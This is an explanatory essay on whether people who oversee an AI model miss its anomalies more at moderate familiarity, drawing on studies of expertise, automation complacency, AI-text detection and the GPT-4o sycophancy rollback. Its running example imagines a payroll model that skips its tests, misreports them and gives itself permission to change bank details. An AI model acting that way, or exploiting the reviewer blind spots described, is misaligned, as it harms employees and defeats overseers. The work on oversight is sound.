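Chess provides a cleaner measurement of how a familiar idea can block a better one. In *Inflexibility of Experts*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet gave players problems with a familiar solution and a better, less familiar one. The familiar solution stopped even experts from finding the better one, and reduced their performance to about that of players three standard deviations weaker. That is roughly 600 points on the usual chess rating scale, a gap at which the weaker player can expect to score about three points in 100 games.

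The stronger the experts were, the less the familiar solution held them back. This resembles the difference between ordinary and outstanding radiologists, and it supports half of the middle-dip hypothesis, that people with thorough knowledge avoid the problem.

It gives less support to the other half. A beginner who doesn't know the familiar solution can't be distracted by it, so fixation must grow before it shrinks. But that beginner is also unlikely to find the better move. Avoiding the distraction would help only someone who had another way to find the answer. Ana has one in the payroll example, because she can run the tests without knowing anything about the model.

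The distraction also depends on the familiar move being reasonably good. In a later eye-tracking experiment, all the experts and most of the novices avoided the familiar move when it was a blunder. Ben is therefore most likely to be misled by a message with a plausible innocent explanation.

### Missing what nobody was looking for

Someone concentrating on one task can fail to see something obvious but unrelated, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. For example, an overseer checking every tax figure in a payroll program might not notice that the model has also given itself permission to change employees' bank details.

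In a 2013 experiment by Drew, Võ and Wolfe, 24 radiologists searched sets of lung scans for nodules. The last set contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, and 20 of the 24 did not report it. Eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it, according to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*. None of the 25 people in a second group, who had no medical training, noticed the gorilla. The radiologists were far better at finding nodules, but their skill did little to help them notice something they weren't looking for.

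*Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reviews this experiment and others like it. The table shows how many people noticed the unexpected item in the studies that reported results by experience level.

| Unexpected item | Least experienced | Middle | Most experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnected oxygen supply in a resuscitation video | 20% of 56 | 23% of 43 | 30% of 43 |
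| Gorilla in a chest X-ray, shown to anaesthetists | 7% of 152 | 5% of 279 | 3% of 268 |
| Gorilla in a lung scan | 0% of 25 | – | 17% of 24 |
| Gorilla in an X-ray, shown to chiropractic students | 4% of 25 | – | 35% of 26 |
| Patient's head moving in a surgery video | 83% of 46 | – | 42% of 31 |

In the second row, the first column shows residents, the middle column combines anaesthetists with up to ten years of experience, and the last column shows those with more than ten.

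Only the first two rows of the table compare three levels of experience, and in neither did the middle group notice the least. Noticing rises with experience in one and falls in the other, but both trends are small enough to be chance. The largest difference in the table is for the moving head, which the least experienced group noticed more often. A possible explanation, suggested in that study, is that medical students are less selective than qualified anaesthetists about what counts as a signal.

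Robson and Tangen (2023), in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, found a similar disadvantage for experts. They hid a gorilla in a print during a fingerprint-matching task, and professional analysts were more likely than novices to miss it when it was large. Robson and Tangen regard this as a likely result of expertise rather than a flaw, because analysts learn to filter out whatever doesn't help them match prints. The gorilla was irrelevant to the matching task, but an overseer may filter out something that matters.

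In one experiment that Hults and colleagues review, 50 radiologists looked for lung nodules in a scan that also showed a large breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Two thirds failed to report the mass and 30% failed to report the lymph nodes, and years of experience made no difference. But in a simulated traffic stop, a third of experienced police officers missed a gun on the dashboard, compared with 58% of trainees. Police have good reason to look for a gun during a traffic stop, so experience may have helped because the officers had learned where to look.

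Experience may help mainly by turning surprises into things people half expect. Hults and colleagues suggest that training can do this without making people better at noticing truly unexpected things. Chloe notices the missing list because she has seen the model omit it before. Her year of experience might not help her notice something the model had never done.

These studies can't show whether experience changed people's sensitivity or their criterion, because they record only whether people noticed the item and don't measure false alarms. Each person can also provide only one clean result, because people look for gorillas once they've heard about one.

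### Errors in a text the reader already knows

Proofreading is closer to an overseer's work than reading scans is, and here the learner does become familiar with a particular text. In *Proofreading familiar text*, Levy asked how knowing a passage affects people's ability to see visual errors when they reread it. Familiarity might hurt, because readers who know what comes next could see the word they expect instead of the one on the page.

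Levy and Begin found the opposite in 1984, in experiments that corrected a possible flaw in Levy's earlier work. Readers detected errors faster and more accurately in familiar texts. They still analysed both the look of the words and their meaning, so they were not skimming. The results best fitted the explanation that familiar passages take less effort to read, which leaves more attention for finding errors.

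If the same is true of a model's style, Ben should be better than Ana at spotting a wrong word or a missing line, because he no longer has to make an effort to follow the usual layout. This contradicts the suggestion that an overseer who has just learned a model's style will waste attention on it.

However, these readers had seen the same passage before, whereas an overseer usually reads a new message in a familiar style. The two situations are most alike when a model sends nearly the same report every day and only a few figures change. The readers were also looking for errors that were visible on the page. A false but correctly spelled sentence might be easier to accept when it takes less effort to read.

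Writers often complain that they can't see the mistakes in their own drafts, but this may be because they know what they meant to say and read that instead. Ben doesn't know what the payroll message was meant to say, so the writers' experience may not conflict with this result. An AI overseer that checks the output of another copy of itself may be closer to the writer's position.

### Better memory and too much confidence

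In *On the origin of intermediate effects in clinical case recall*, Schmidt and Boshuizen (1993) asked people with different levels of medical expertise to study a patient's case and then recall as much of it as they could. Medical students partway through their training recalled more than either beginners or experts. This "intermediate effect" disappeared when Schmidt and Boshuizen limited the study time.

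The effect is a mid-training peak in memory, so it does not directly support the middle-dip hypothesis. Experts may recall less because they need fewer details to reach a diagnosis. In a dentistry study by Eberhard, Klomp and colleagues (2009), fifth-year students wrote down more about the cases than third-year students, fourth-year students or experts, but diagnoses became more accurate with experience.

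The memory effect does not always appear. *A failure to reproduce the intermediate effect in clinical case recall* (1998) reports a close replication of Schmidt and Boshuizen's work with second-, fourth- and sixth-year medical students and internists (specialists in internal medicine). Participants studied four cases for 30 seconds to three minutes each. Diagnostic accuracy again rose with expertise, but the intermediate group did not recall more than the others.

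Confidence develops differently. *Overconfidence among beginners* attributes the early surge of confidence in its "zombie disease" experiments to enthusiastic, error-filled theories that people formed after only a few cases. Later cases exposed some of the errors. Similarly, Ben might decide after three good reports that "all tests pass" is a reliable sign, and then read the next 57 messages with that theory in mind.

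Two further studies found a similar pattern in financial knowledge. People's ratings of their own knowledge jumped in young adulthood, then levelled off until late in life, while their actual knowledge grew slowly and steadily.

Performance did not get worse in any of this work as people learned, so any extra misses would have to come from overconfident people checking less.

### How common is a dip in training?

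If trainees regularly got worse partway through training, large studies of radiology residents should show it. The largest, *Development of competence in volumetric image interpretation in radiology residents*, covers 3,097 results from a test that residents took every six months during five years of training. The typical score rose at each of the ten stages, from 19 to 57. On questions about two-dimensional images, it stayed at 62 for one half-year late in training but never fell. These averages could still hide a dip limited to unusual films, since most of the questions were text only and few of the images may have been unusual.

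Records of real cases show a less clear pattern. According to *Radiology resident interpretations of on call imaging studies*, the share of readings with any discrepancy fell steadily over four years of residency, from 4.6% to 3.9%. The share with a discrepancy in the two more serious grades was 1.00% in the first year, 1.14% in the second, 1.03% in the third and 0.98% in the fourth. The second-year rate is the highest, as the hypothesis would predict, but it exceeds the first-year rate by only about one reading in 700. The mix of work could easily explain such a small difference. Serious discrepancies occurred in 2.5% of body CT scans and only 0.65% of plain X-rays, so second-year residents would look worse if body CT scans made up a slightly larger share of their readings.

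A University of Iowa study, reported by the trade news site AuntMinnie in *Experience is key to fewer errors in radiograph interpretations*, seems to show a much larger dip. First-year residents had no discrepancies, second-year residents had them in 3.1% of cases, and third- and fourth-year residents had them in 0.9% and 0.6%. But the first-year residents had read only 82 cases. If their true rate had also been 3.1%, they would have had about one chance in 13 of having no discrepancies. The later fall is harder to explain by chance, since third- and fourth-year residents had two discrepancies in 279 cases, where a rate of 3.1% would have produced between eight and nine. The study is therefore better evidence that residents improve after the second year than that they get worse before it.

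*Resident case volume correlates with clinical performance* found the opposite of a dip: among 37 residents, those who had read more cases performed better, up to about 16,000 cases, and worse beyond that. Judging by the spread of the totals, probably only three or four residents had read more than 16,000. The study also compared residents by their totals over the whole of training, so it does not show that anyone got worse during training. Those with the highest totals may have worked too fast.

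Evidence from dermatology goes against the claim that ordinary specialists do worse with unusual cases. Norman, Brooks and colleagues compared residents, general practitioners and dermatologists, and found that dermatologists made about a third as many errors as residents. About 60% of the errors at every level were on atypical cases, so dermatologists had improved as much on these as on typical cases. The ordinary radiologists in the 1998 study, by contrast, had become worse on atypical cases.

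A general dip partway through training therefore looks unlikely, or too small to matter much. The results from Lesgold and Raufaste are consistent with a narrower dip, in which people who have learned the usual pattern miss a feature that doesn't fit it. Of the studies here, only those two found that detection itself was worst at an intermediate level, and both used only a small selection of films.

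## Does experience with AI make people check it less?

Someone who has never seen the payroll model may have used other AI models for years, and that experience could change how readily they accept an AI's work. Researchers in one large study predicted that people with a moderate amount of general AI experience would rely on AI the most, and found that they did.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) builds on Sanchez and Dunning's work on overconfident beginners. Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew nothing about AI to be too wary of its advice (algorithm aversion), people who knew a little to follow it too readily (automation bias), and people who knew a lot to follow it about as often as they should.

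About 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan, looked at pictures of aircraft and judged whether each belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds in which the picture hid some or all of the features they needed and they had seven or ten seconds to answer. In eight rounds out of nine, on average, they then saw a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could change their answer. The suggestion was right or wrong at random.

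Horowitz and Kahn scored people's background in AI on three scales: knowledge, familiarity and experience. They measured knowledge with two quiz questions. "Familiarity" meant having heard or read about AI, which is different from knowing how one model behaves. Experience covered programming and using applications that people recognised as AI. A combined index gave knowledge half as much weight as each of the other two. The table shows how often people changed their answer after advice from the AI, as estimated from curves they fitted to the data.

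| Measure of background in AI | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Combined index | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Reliance peaked between the extremes on all four measures. Horowitz and Kahn fitted these curves only to rounds with AI advice, so people in the middle may also have been more willing to follow a human analyst.

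### Does more switching mean more misses?

In this task, accepting wrong advice is the counterpart of a miss. But the main analysis in the 2023 preprint counts every change of answer, including those where right advice corrected a wrong first answer. If people in the middle followed all advice more readily, they would have accepted more advice of both kinds, wrong and right. In the criterion model, they would have needed more evidence to reject a suggestion, but would have been no worse at telling good suggestions from bad ones.

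The effect on accuracy would also have been tiny. Participants averaged 2.65 right answers in the five practice rounds, or 53%, hardly better than guessing. If their first answers in the real rounds were equally good, and they were as willing to switch to wrong advice as to right advice, then 53 of every 100 switches would change a right answer to a wrong one and 47 would do the reverse. Raising the switching rate from 19% to 29% would therefore lower accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points.

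One figure in the preprint's appendix does separate good switches from bad ones. Among people who had done poorly in the practice rounds, about 50% of switches after AI advice corrected a mistake when the person had little background in AI, compared with nearly 70% when the person had a lot. So within this group, people with more background were better at choosing when to follow the AI.

This could cancel the hump entirely. The preprint gives the share of corrections only at the two ends of the combined index, so this example uses an invented figure of 60% for the middle.

 

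Wrong switches would then make up 10% of rounds at the lowest score (half of 20%), 10% in the middle (40% of 25%) and about 5% at the highest score (30% of 16%). People in the middle would rely on the AI most but accept no more wrong advice than people who knew nothing about it. The switching rates come from the whole sample and the accuracy figures from only part of it, so this is an illustration rather than an estimate. Still, it shows that higher reliance among people in the middle does not by itself mean they are worse at detecting errors.

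### Where is the top of the hump?

To fit a curve that could bend, Horowitz and Kahn included both the index and its square in their regression. With x for a person's score on the combined index, background changes the log-odds of switching by

1.289x − 1.547x²

This expression is largest at x = 1.289/(2 × 1.547), or about 0.42. But three quarters of the participants scored below roughly 0.31, so most of them were on the rising side of the fitted curve. The plain averages also form a hump, but they peak much earlier, near the typical score of about 0.2, and then fall and level off. Someone who had to set the "moderate" level before a new experiment would not know which peak to use.

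The fall at the upper end is less certain than it looks in the table. The highest score in the sample was 0.86, where the formula gives a switching rate of about 19%. It gives 16% only at a score of 1, which nobody reached. A negative squared term can also come from a curve that rises and then flattens, and too few people scored near the top to show which shape is right. Only 25 of the 9,016 participants answered both quiz questions fully correctly.

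The preprint also dates from June 2023, when people could count as experienced with AI if they had used an application and recognised that it contained AI. The adviser in the experiment was a scripted algorithm. Participants knew it only from a short description and had no opportunity to learn how it normally behaved.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) used the same task to compare 236 United States Military Academy cadets who had training in AI with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets' trust in the algorithm matched its reliability better. This fits the idea that thorough knowledge protects against over-reliance, but the cadets had also had military training, and Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove training caused the difference. With only two groups, the comparison also cannot show whether over-reliance peaks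 at moderate knowledge.

### Hidden defects in an agent's code

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) directly counted the faults that 36 programmers missed while completing six small Python tasks with an AI agent that wrote the code. Two of the agent's solutions were correct, two had an error that made the supplied tests fail, and two had a defect that the tests did not catch. The programmers had to get the tests to pass before moving on, but they were warned in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functions.

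In one task, the agent had to keep a running total of a member's charges, and it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A programmer could expose this defect by entering a charge and an equal refund, because the total should then be zero. Overall, the programmers fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects with a recorded result.

More skilled programmers fixed more of the hidden defects. The six beginners fixed 16.7%, the 23 intermediate programmers 39.1% and the seven advanced programmers 57.1%. The beginner and advanced groups were small, and the beginners' figure amounts to two defects out of 12, but the results show no sign that intermediate programmers did worse than beginners.

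Dissanayake and colleagues detected no difference in thoroughness or success between programmers who often gave AI agents jobs with several steps and those who seldom did. This is some evidence against a strong, steady rise or fall with experience, although 36 people are too few to rule out a modest one. It may be only weak evidence against a dip at moderate experience. They tested the effect of Python skill with a rank correlation, which measures whether one thing tends to rise or fall with another. If they tested experience with agents in the same way, good detection at both ends and poor detection in the middle could have produced a correlation near zero.

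The programmers' confidence gave almost no indication that they had missed a defect. In 34 of the 43 cases where a hidden defect survived (79%), the programmer rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at four or five out of five. Time spent was a better indicator, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where programmers fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not.

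### Checking the wrong thing

Few misses came from a complete failure to check. In 65 of the 71 cases, the programmer did something beyond running the required tests, but in 23 of those the extra check was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to look over its own code. Programmers produced evidence that exposed the defect in only 35 cases, and in five of those they did not recognise what it meant.

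Lijo's model of checking, in which the chance of finding a fault depends on the time an overseer spends, therefore leaves out which checks the overseer chooses. Ben could spend an hour rerunning the payroll model's own example and learn nothing about refunds. If he has learned which checks usually pass, he may even repeat them because they are quick and reassuring.

The programmers improved during the experiment. They did three tasks, saw how their solutions had performed in fuller testing, and then did three more with the same agent. The percentages below are shares of the hidden defects in each round.

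| What the programmer did | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Checked beyond the required tests | 92% | 91% |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 50% | 63% |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 42% | 57% |
| Recognised the defect | 31% | 54% |
| Fixed it | 28% | 51% |

People were no more likely to check in the second round, but they chose better things to check and understood the results better. They had become slightly more familiar with the agent, and they missed fewer of its defects. However, the feedback may have taught them what the experiment was testing, and they had also practiced the tasks. Four of the agent's six solutions were faulty, so nobody saw a long run of good work like the one that makes Ben trust the payroll model.

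### One good result after a failure

A visible failure seemed to make the programmers more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects (50%) that came immediately after a task with failing tests, but only 1 of 11 (9.1%) when the agent had produced one correct solution in between.

The second figure comes from only six people. The defects also varied widely in difficulty, with programmers fixing 8% of the hardest and 75% of the easiest. The overall difference remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, but they call it suggestive, partly because the comparison was exploratory.

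The fall in detection to 9.1% is also odd. Programmers fixed 14 of the 36 hidden defects (39%) that came before the visible failure in the same round. Half of those were in the second round, after programmers had seen a failure in the first, so 39% is only a rough guide to how well they did without a recent warning. But if a failure puts people on their guard for a short time, detection should later return to about its usual level, not drop far below it. If the true rate were 39%, the chance of at most one success in 11 independent attempts would be about 1 in 30. Either the correct solution made people less careful than usual, or luck exaggerated the fall.

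If a single good result really can undo the effect of a failure, Ben would have very little caution left after sixty good messages. Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users, one of whom described this change: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

### Complacency with reliable machines

Pilots faced a similar problem long before language models existed. As cockpits became more automated, their work shifted from operating systems to watching for rare failures. Aviation researchers call poor monitoring "complacency" when it comes from an unjustified assumption that all is well.

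In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) had 24 adults do three jobs at once in a flight simulation. The participants kept a target centred by hand, managed fuel by hand, and caught malfunctions missed by an automatic system that monitored four gauges and corrected the malfunctions it detected. For half of the participants, the system consistently caught either 14 or nine of every 16 malfunctions. For the other half, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes.

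Both groups did about equally well in the first ten minutes. After that, people with the changeable system did reliably better. After the first 40 minutes, they caught more than 80% of the malfunctions the system missed, while the detection rate of people with the constant system stayed low. In the last 20 minutes of the two-hour experiment, the automatic system stopped correcting anything. People who had used the constant system then improved, but they did not catch up.

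This supports the idea that familiarity with a consistent machine can quickly make people worse at noticing its failures. There was no sign of the recovery that the middle-dip hypothesis also requires, although two hours is short compared with Chloe's year. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, complacency affects both naive and expert participants, and simple practice does not overcome it. If the same is true of overseers, Chloe's year will protect her only if it has taught her something more specific than how to do the job.

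The experiment also fits poorly with the explanation that Ben misses anomalies because he expects fewer of them. People whose system missed seven of 16 malfunctions had good reason to expect more failures than people whose system missed two, yet the two groups did not differ reliably. Each group probably had only six people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. But the system's consistency seems to have mattered more than how many malfunctions it missed.

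Competition for attention is a likely reason. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) found that people whose only job was to watch the gauges detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. A reviewer who reads the payroll model's messages between meetings may therefore grow complacent, while one who does nothing else stays alert. An experiment that gives reviewers only one task could miss this complacency.

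### When one kind of fault is very rare

When targets are rare, people need more evidence before they report one, so they miss more of them, even when searching is their only job. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner drew attention to this problem in 2005. Miss rates have been as high as 30% among radiologists and 95% among baggage screeners, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

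Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven ways of reducing these misses, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that worked was inserting short bursts of images in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right. The bursts also increased false alarms, as one would expect if they changed the searchers' criterion. Slowing people down did not help, so haste alone does not explain the misses.

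A particular kind of target can be rare even when targets in general are not. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15%. Some of this gap may come from how easy the items were to see, but the result suggests that regular small faults would not keep an overseer alert to an unusual serious one.

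It also limits what Chloe can learn in a year. If she reads sixty messages every two weeks, as Ben does, she reads about 1,560 a year. A kind of anomaly that occurs in 0.15% of messages would appear about twice, and she could easily miss it both times. Chloe's advantage in the payroll example depends on the model having omitted its list of commands often enough for her to learn what the omission means.

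### Deferring to the model on hard questions

Experienced users may also stop judging the model's answers on unfamiliar subjects. In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who could talk to an AI model answered hard questions better than either people or the model alone. This seemed to show that people can supervise a model that knows more than they do. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the conversations and reached a less hopeful conclusion.

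On factual questions, people sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly. They did best when they sent none. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many people answered on their own when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's.

This can look like good oversight. Suppose a reviewer knows the answers to 30% of the questions, and the model is right 75% of the time, whether or not the reviewer knows the answer. The reviewer will get 30% right on their own and another 52.5% (75% of the remaining 70%) by accepting the model's answers. The total of 82.5% is higher than either would score alone, even though the reviewer caught no errors on the questions they couldn't answer. The advantage disappears once the model correctly answers every question the reviewer can.

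Recchia and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 106 freelancers judged answers that a version of GPT-4 gave to 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. The freelancers knew the model was usually but not always right. They judged each answer after reading it, researched it online for about 20 minutes, and then judged it again.

Their final answers were right 73–74% of the time, while accepting every answer from the model would have scored 75%. They moved less towards the model's answer when it was wrong than when it was right, so their judgment had some value. But even when the model was wrong, doing research made them more confident in its answer on average. Many took the absence of contradicting evidence as confirmation.

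The more likely a check is to find an error, the more a clean result should reassure someone. If a check has a chance h of exposing an existing error and never raises a false alarm, a clean result multiplies the odds of an error by 1 − h. With a model that is wrong 25% of the time, a clean result from a check that exposes 80% of errors cuts the chance of an error to about 6%, while one from a check that exposes 10% cuts it only to about 23%. Someone who treats the weak check like the strong one will be far too confident, as the programmers were when they reran the supplied example.

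The freelancers trusted the model without long experience of it because the researchers had told them it was usually right. Newcomers to a well-known model may also believe this from the start. If so, Ana would be no more suspicious than Ben, and growing trust could not explain a dip in anomaly spotting.

### Knowing about AI and feeling sure

*Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study by Fernandes and colleagues, which found that understanding how AI works did not make people more careful. In the first of two experiments, 246 people used ChatGPT to answer 20 logic questions from a law school admission test. They scored about 13 on average, about three points more than an earlier group who worked without AI, but they thought they had scored about 17.

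People who understood AI better were more confident in their answers and less accurate in judging how well they had done. In the second experiment, with 452 people, a bonus for correctly estimating their own scores did not remove the overconfidence. In the chat logs, most participants pasted in the questions and accepted the AI's answers with little challenge.

The study measured how well people judged their own scores, not how many of the AI's errors they caught. Overconfidence could lead people to check less, but Dissanayake and colleagues found that programmers were about equally confident whether they had fixed a defect or missed it. Confidence may therefore be a poor predictor of who will miss defects.

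Confidence can rise with knowledge of AI overall and still fall among the people who know the most, so the link between the two does not contradict Horowitz and Kahn's hump. Fernandes and colleagues also measured knowledge with a scale designed for non-experts, so even their highest scorers may have known only a moderate amount about AI.

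## Can overseers who know a model's style tell when it behaves oddly?

Someone who reads a lot of AI text may learn to tell it from human writing, to guess which model wrote it, or to notice when a model they know departs from its habits. Only the last skill would help Ben with the payroll model's missing list. But researchers have measured the first two better, and their results show how much people and machines can learn from style.

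### Telling AI text from human text

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, asked people to judge whether a human or a language model wrote each of 300 English non-fiction articles, in five rounds of 60. Half the articles in each round came from American publications such as *National Geographic*, and a language model wrote the other half from the same titles. The readers never learned which of their answers were right.

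GPT-4o wrote the AI articles in the first round. Four people who rarely or never used AI for writing caught 57% of them but also mistook about 52% of the human articles for AI, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of only 0.1. Five people who often used AI for writing caught 93% and mistook about 4% of the human articles for AI, for a d′ of about 3.2. The inexperienced readers were almost as confident, rating their certainty at 4.0 out of 5, compared with 4.4 for the experienced readers.

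Both groups paid attention to vocabulary and grammar, but the inexperienced readers had the wrong expectations. They took any fancy word as a sign of AI, while the experienced readers knew which words models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial". The inexperienced readers also expected AI to make more grammatical mistakes than people, when it makes fewer. A newcomer like Ana may start with a false idea of what is normal, which could be worse than having none.

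The experienced readers explained every decision in writing. They mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations and sentence structure, such as a habit of listing exactly three items, in 36%. They mentioned grammar and punctuation in about a quarter of them, and originality in a similar share.

Later rounds used newer models and disguised text. In one, GPT-4o reworded its articles sentence by sentence. For the last round, Russell and colleagues paid the experts to list the clues they looked for, compiled the lists into a guide, and told o1-Pro to write articles that would fool a reader who followed the guide. The table shows the share of AI articles each expert caught.

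| Reader | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, reworded | o1-Pro | o1-Pro, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 97% | 100% | 100% | 97% | 90% |
| Expert 2 | 97% | 80% | 87% | 90% | 87% |
| Expert 3 | 87% | 100% | 93% | 17% | 0% |
| Expert 4 | 90% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Expert 5 | 93% | 93% | 93% | 93% | 93% |
| Majority vote | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% |

The experts' majority vote was wrong about only one of the 300 articles. It did so well partly because the experts looked at different things. Only Expert 1 noticed the names that models often invent (an Emily or a Sarah appeared in 63% of GPT-4o's articles), while Expert 4 concentrated on how the article flowed and Expert 5 on whether the quotations sounded natural.

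Expert 3 had come to treat contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, and o1-Pro used both. In the two o1-Pro rounds, Expert 3 missed 55 of the 60 AI articles but wrongly flagged only one human article. An overseer with the same problem would raise few false alarms and might believe that nothing was wrong.

### Experts chosen for their accuracy

Frequent use of AI was not enough to make someone an expert. Russell and colleagues wanted to know how well the best human readers could do, so they selected for accuracy. After one member of their original group did very well, they recruited ten more people who frequently used AI and had experience editing its text. Five failed a short test on difficult articles and another scored below 90% in the first round, so only four of the ten qualified.

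The experts' first-round figures look better than they should because people had to score high in that round to join the group. The later rounds are a fairer measure, and in those the experts caught 85.5% of the AI articles on average, or 94% without Expert 3.

The study had no group with moderate experience. The closest comparison is between the three experts who used AI weekly and the two who used it daily. In the first round, the weekly users caught 93% of the AI articles and the daily users 92%, but all five had already passed the same test. One of the four inaccurate readers also used AI every day, for work in finance and operations. Using AI to write may therefore matter more than using it often, but nine people are too few to establish that.

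The experts also didn't depend much on knowing a particular model. Only Expert 5 had used Claude before, and three of the others caught more of Claude's articles than Expert 5 did. Expert 2 did worse with Claude, catching 80% and wrongly flagging 30% of the human articles. This expert relied more than the others on typical AI vocabulary and didn't know which words Claude overuses. Apart from Expert 2's case, the study mostly measures experience with AI text in general, while the middle-dip hypothesis is about familiarity with one model.

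Readers can also be good at detecting AI text in other languages. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2025) found an average accuracy of 87.6% across 16 datasets in nine languages. The 19 readers were native speakers who studied or worked with language models, so this study also had no inexperienced or moderately experienced group.

In most of their tests, Wang and colleagues showed people a human text beside an AI text and asked which was human, which is easier than judging one text alone. In the signal detection model, someone who chooses correctly from 87.6% of pairs would judge only 79% of single texts correctly. Accuracy also varied widely, from 100% for Russian news to close to guessing for Arabic tweets and Vietnamese Wikipedia articles. Wang and colleagues think that models imitate Wikipedia well because their training data so often includes it, which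 would leave even an expert little difference in style to detect.

In some tests, the readers saw a few labelled examples first. On Chinese questions and answers, accuracy was 99.6% without examples and 100% with them, so a little exposure did not lower accuracy. But accuracy was so high that any drop would have been hard to detect.

### Telling one model from another

Models have recognisable styles. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on 10,000 responses from each of five chat models, including ChatGPT and Claude. The network identified which model wrote a new response 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Shuffling the words in each response hardly reduced its accuracy, so much of the difference between the models lies in which words they use. The network was still right more than 90% of the time after another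 model had rephrased or translated the text.

The five chat models came from five different companies. When Sun and colleagues instead used four sizes of one model, Qwen2.5, accuracy fell to 59.8% (chance is 25%). For the two sizes that were hardest to tell apart, accuracy was 63.1% (chance is 50%). When they changed only how randomly one model chose its words, there was almost no detectable difference.

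An overseer looking for a departure from habit has a harder job than the network, which had to tell five companies' models apart, because a payroll model that skips its tests still uses the same favourite words.

The experiment offers a small test of how recognition grows with exposure. After ten training examples, the network could tell four models apart 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Accuracy then rose with more examples, with no sign of a dip, and levelled off at about 10,000. However, the network was trained on labelled responses from every model it had to recognise, so it could learn how they differed. Ben has read only one model's messages, and all of them were true.

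### The update that felt slightly off

When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, people who knew the model noticed a change, and OpenAI later withdrew the update. The update combined several changes meant to make better use of users' feedback, their saved history and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. One rewarded the model for responses that users had marked with a thumbs up. OpenAI's early view was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

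The model generally did well on formal tests of behaviour, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to launch it measured sycophancy. Trial users were happy with it too, so the only evidence against launching was the unease of some expert testers.

Reports differ on how much those testers understood. In OpenAI's account, their testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. But according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the updated model too inclined to prolong conversations and validate users. Employees said the team had opened a channel on the company's messaging system to discuss sycophancy. The Decoder, a technology news site, also reports that this team gave a warning and that management overruled it.

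If those reports are right, the testers had identified the fault, and the failure came afterwards, when the company decided how to respond. A vague impression would have been easier to overrule. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, notes that it can be very hard to work out what is wrong with an odd model, and that relying on such judgments feels risky.

The case shows that experienced people can notice something that formal tests miss, but not how reliably they do so, because OpenAI does not say how often its testers have felt the same about updates that turned out to be fine. Suppose, with invented figures, that one update in ten has a serious fault, and that testers sense something wrong with 80% of the faulty updates and 40% of the sound ones. Their unease would then be justified only 18% of the time. If they felt uneasy about only 5% of the sound updates, it would be justified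 64% of the time, and launching against their advice would be much harder to defend. A company would need real figures to know how much weight to give its testers.

The trial users may also have noticed the change and liked it, so their response doesn't show that they were less perceptive than the testers.

### How updates make familiarity go out of date

OpenAI expected the April update to be a fairly subtle change, so it did not announce it in advance. The rollout finished on a Friday, and by Sunday the company could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong.

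That speed is weak evidence of how likely any one person is to notice an unannounced change. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week. If only one in 10,000 had noticed and complained, OpenAI would still have received 50,000 complaints. A company with three reviewers can't count on them to notice such a change as quickly.

GPT-4o had five major updates to its personality and helpfulness in about a year. At that rate, Chloe's model would have changed five times while she was getting to know it, and some of what she learned would no longer be true.

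An outdated idea of normal can increase misses without any warning. In the earlier example of a measurable feature, Chloe flags anything more than two standard deviations above the normal average, so she misses 16% of anomalies and flags 2.3% of normal outputs. Suppose an update lowers every output's score by one standard deviation. If Chloe keeps her old cut-off, she will miss 50% of anomalies and flag only 0.1% of normal outputs. Anomalies still differ from normal outputs as much as before, but she sees fewer flags and may conclude that the model has improved.

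If the update raises every score by one standard deviation instead, she will flag 16% of normal outputs and miss only 2.3% of anomalies. That mistake is easier to discover because she will keep investigating messages that turn out to be fine. But she may then learn to dismiss oddities in general.

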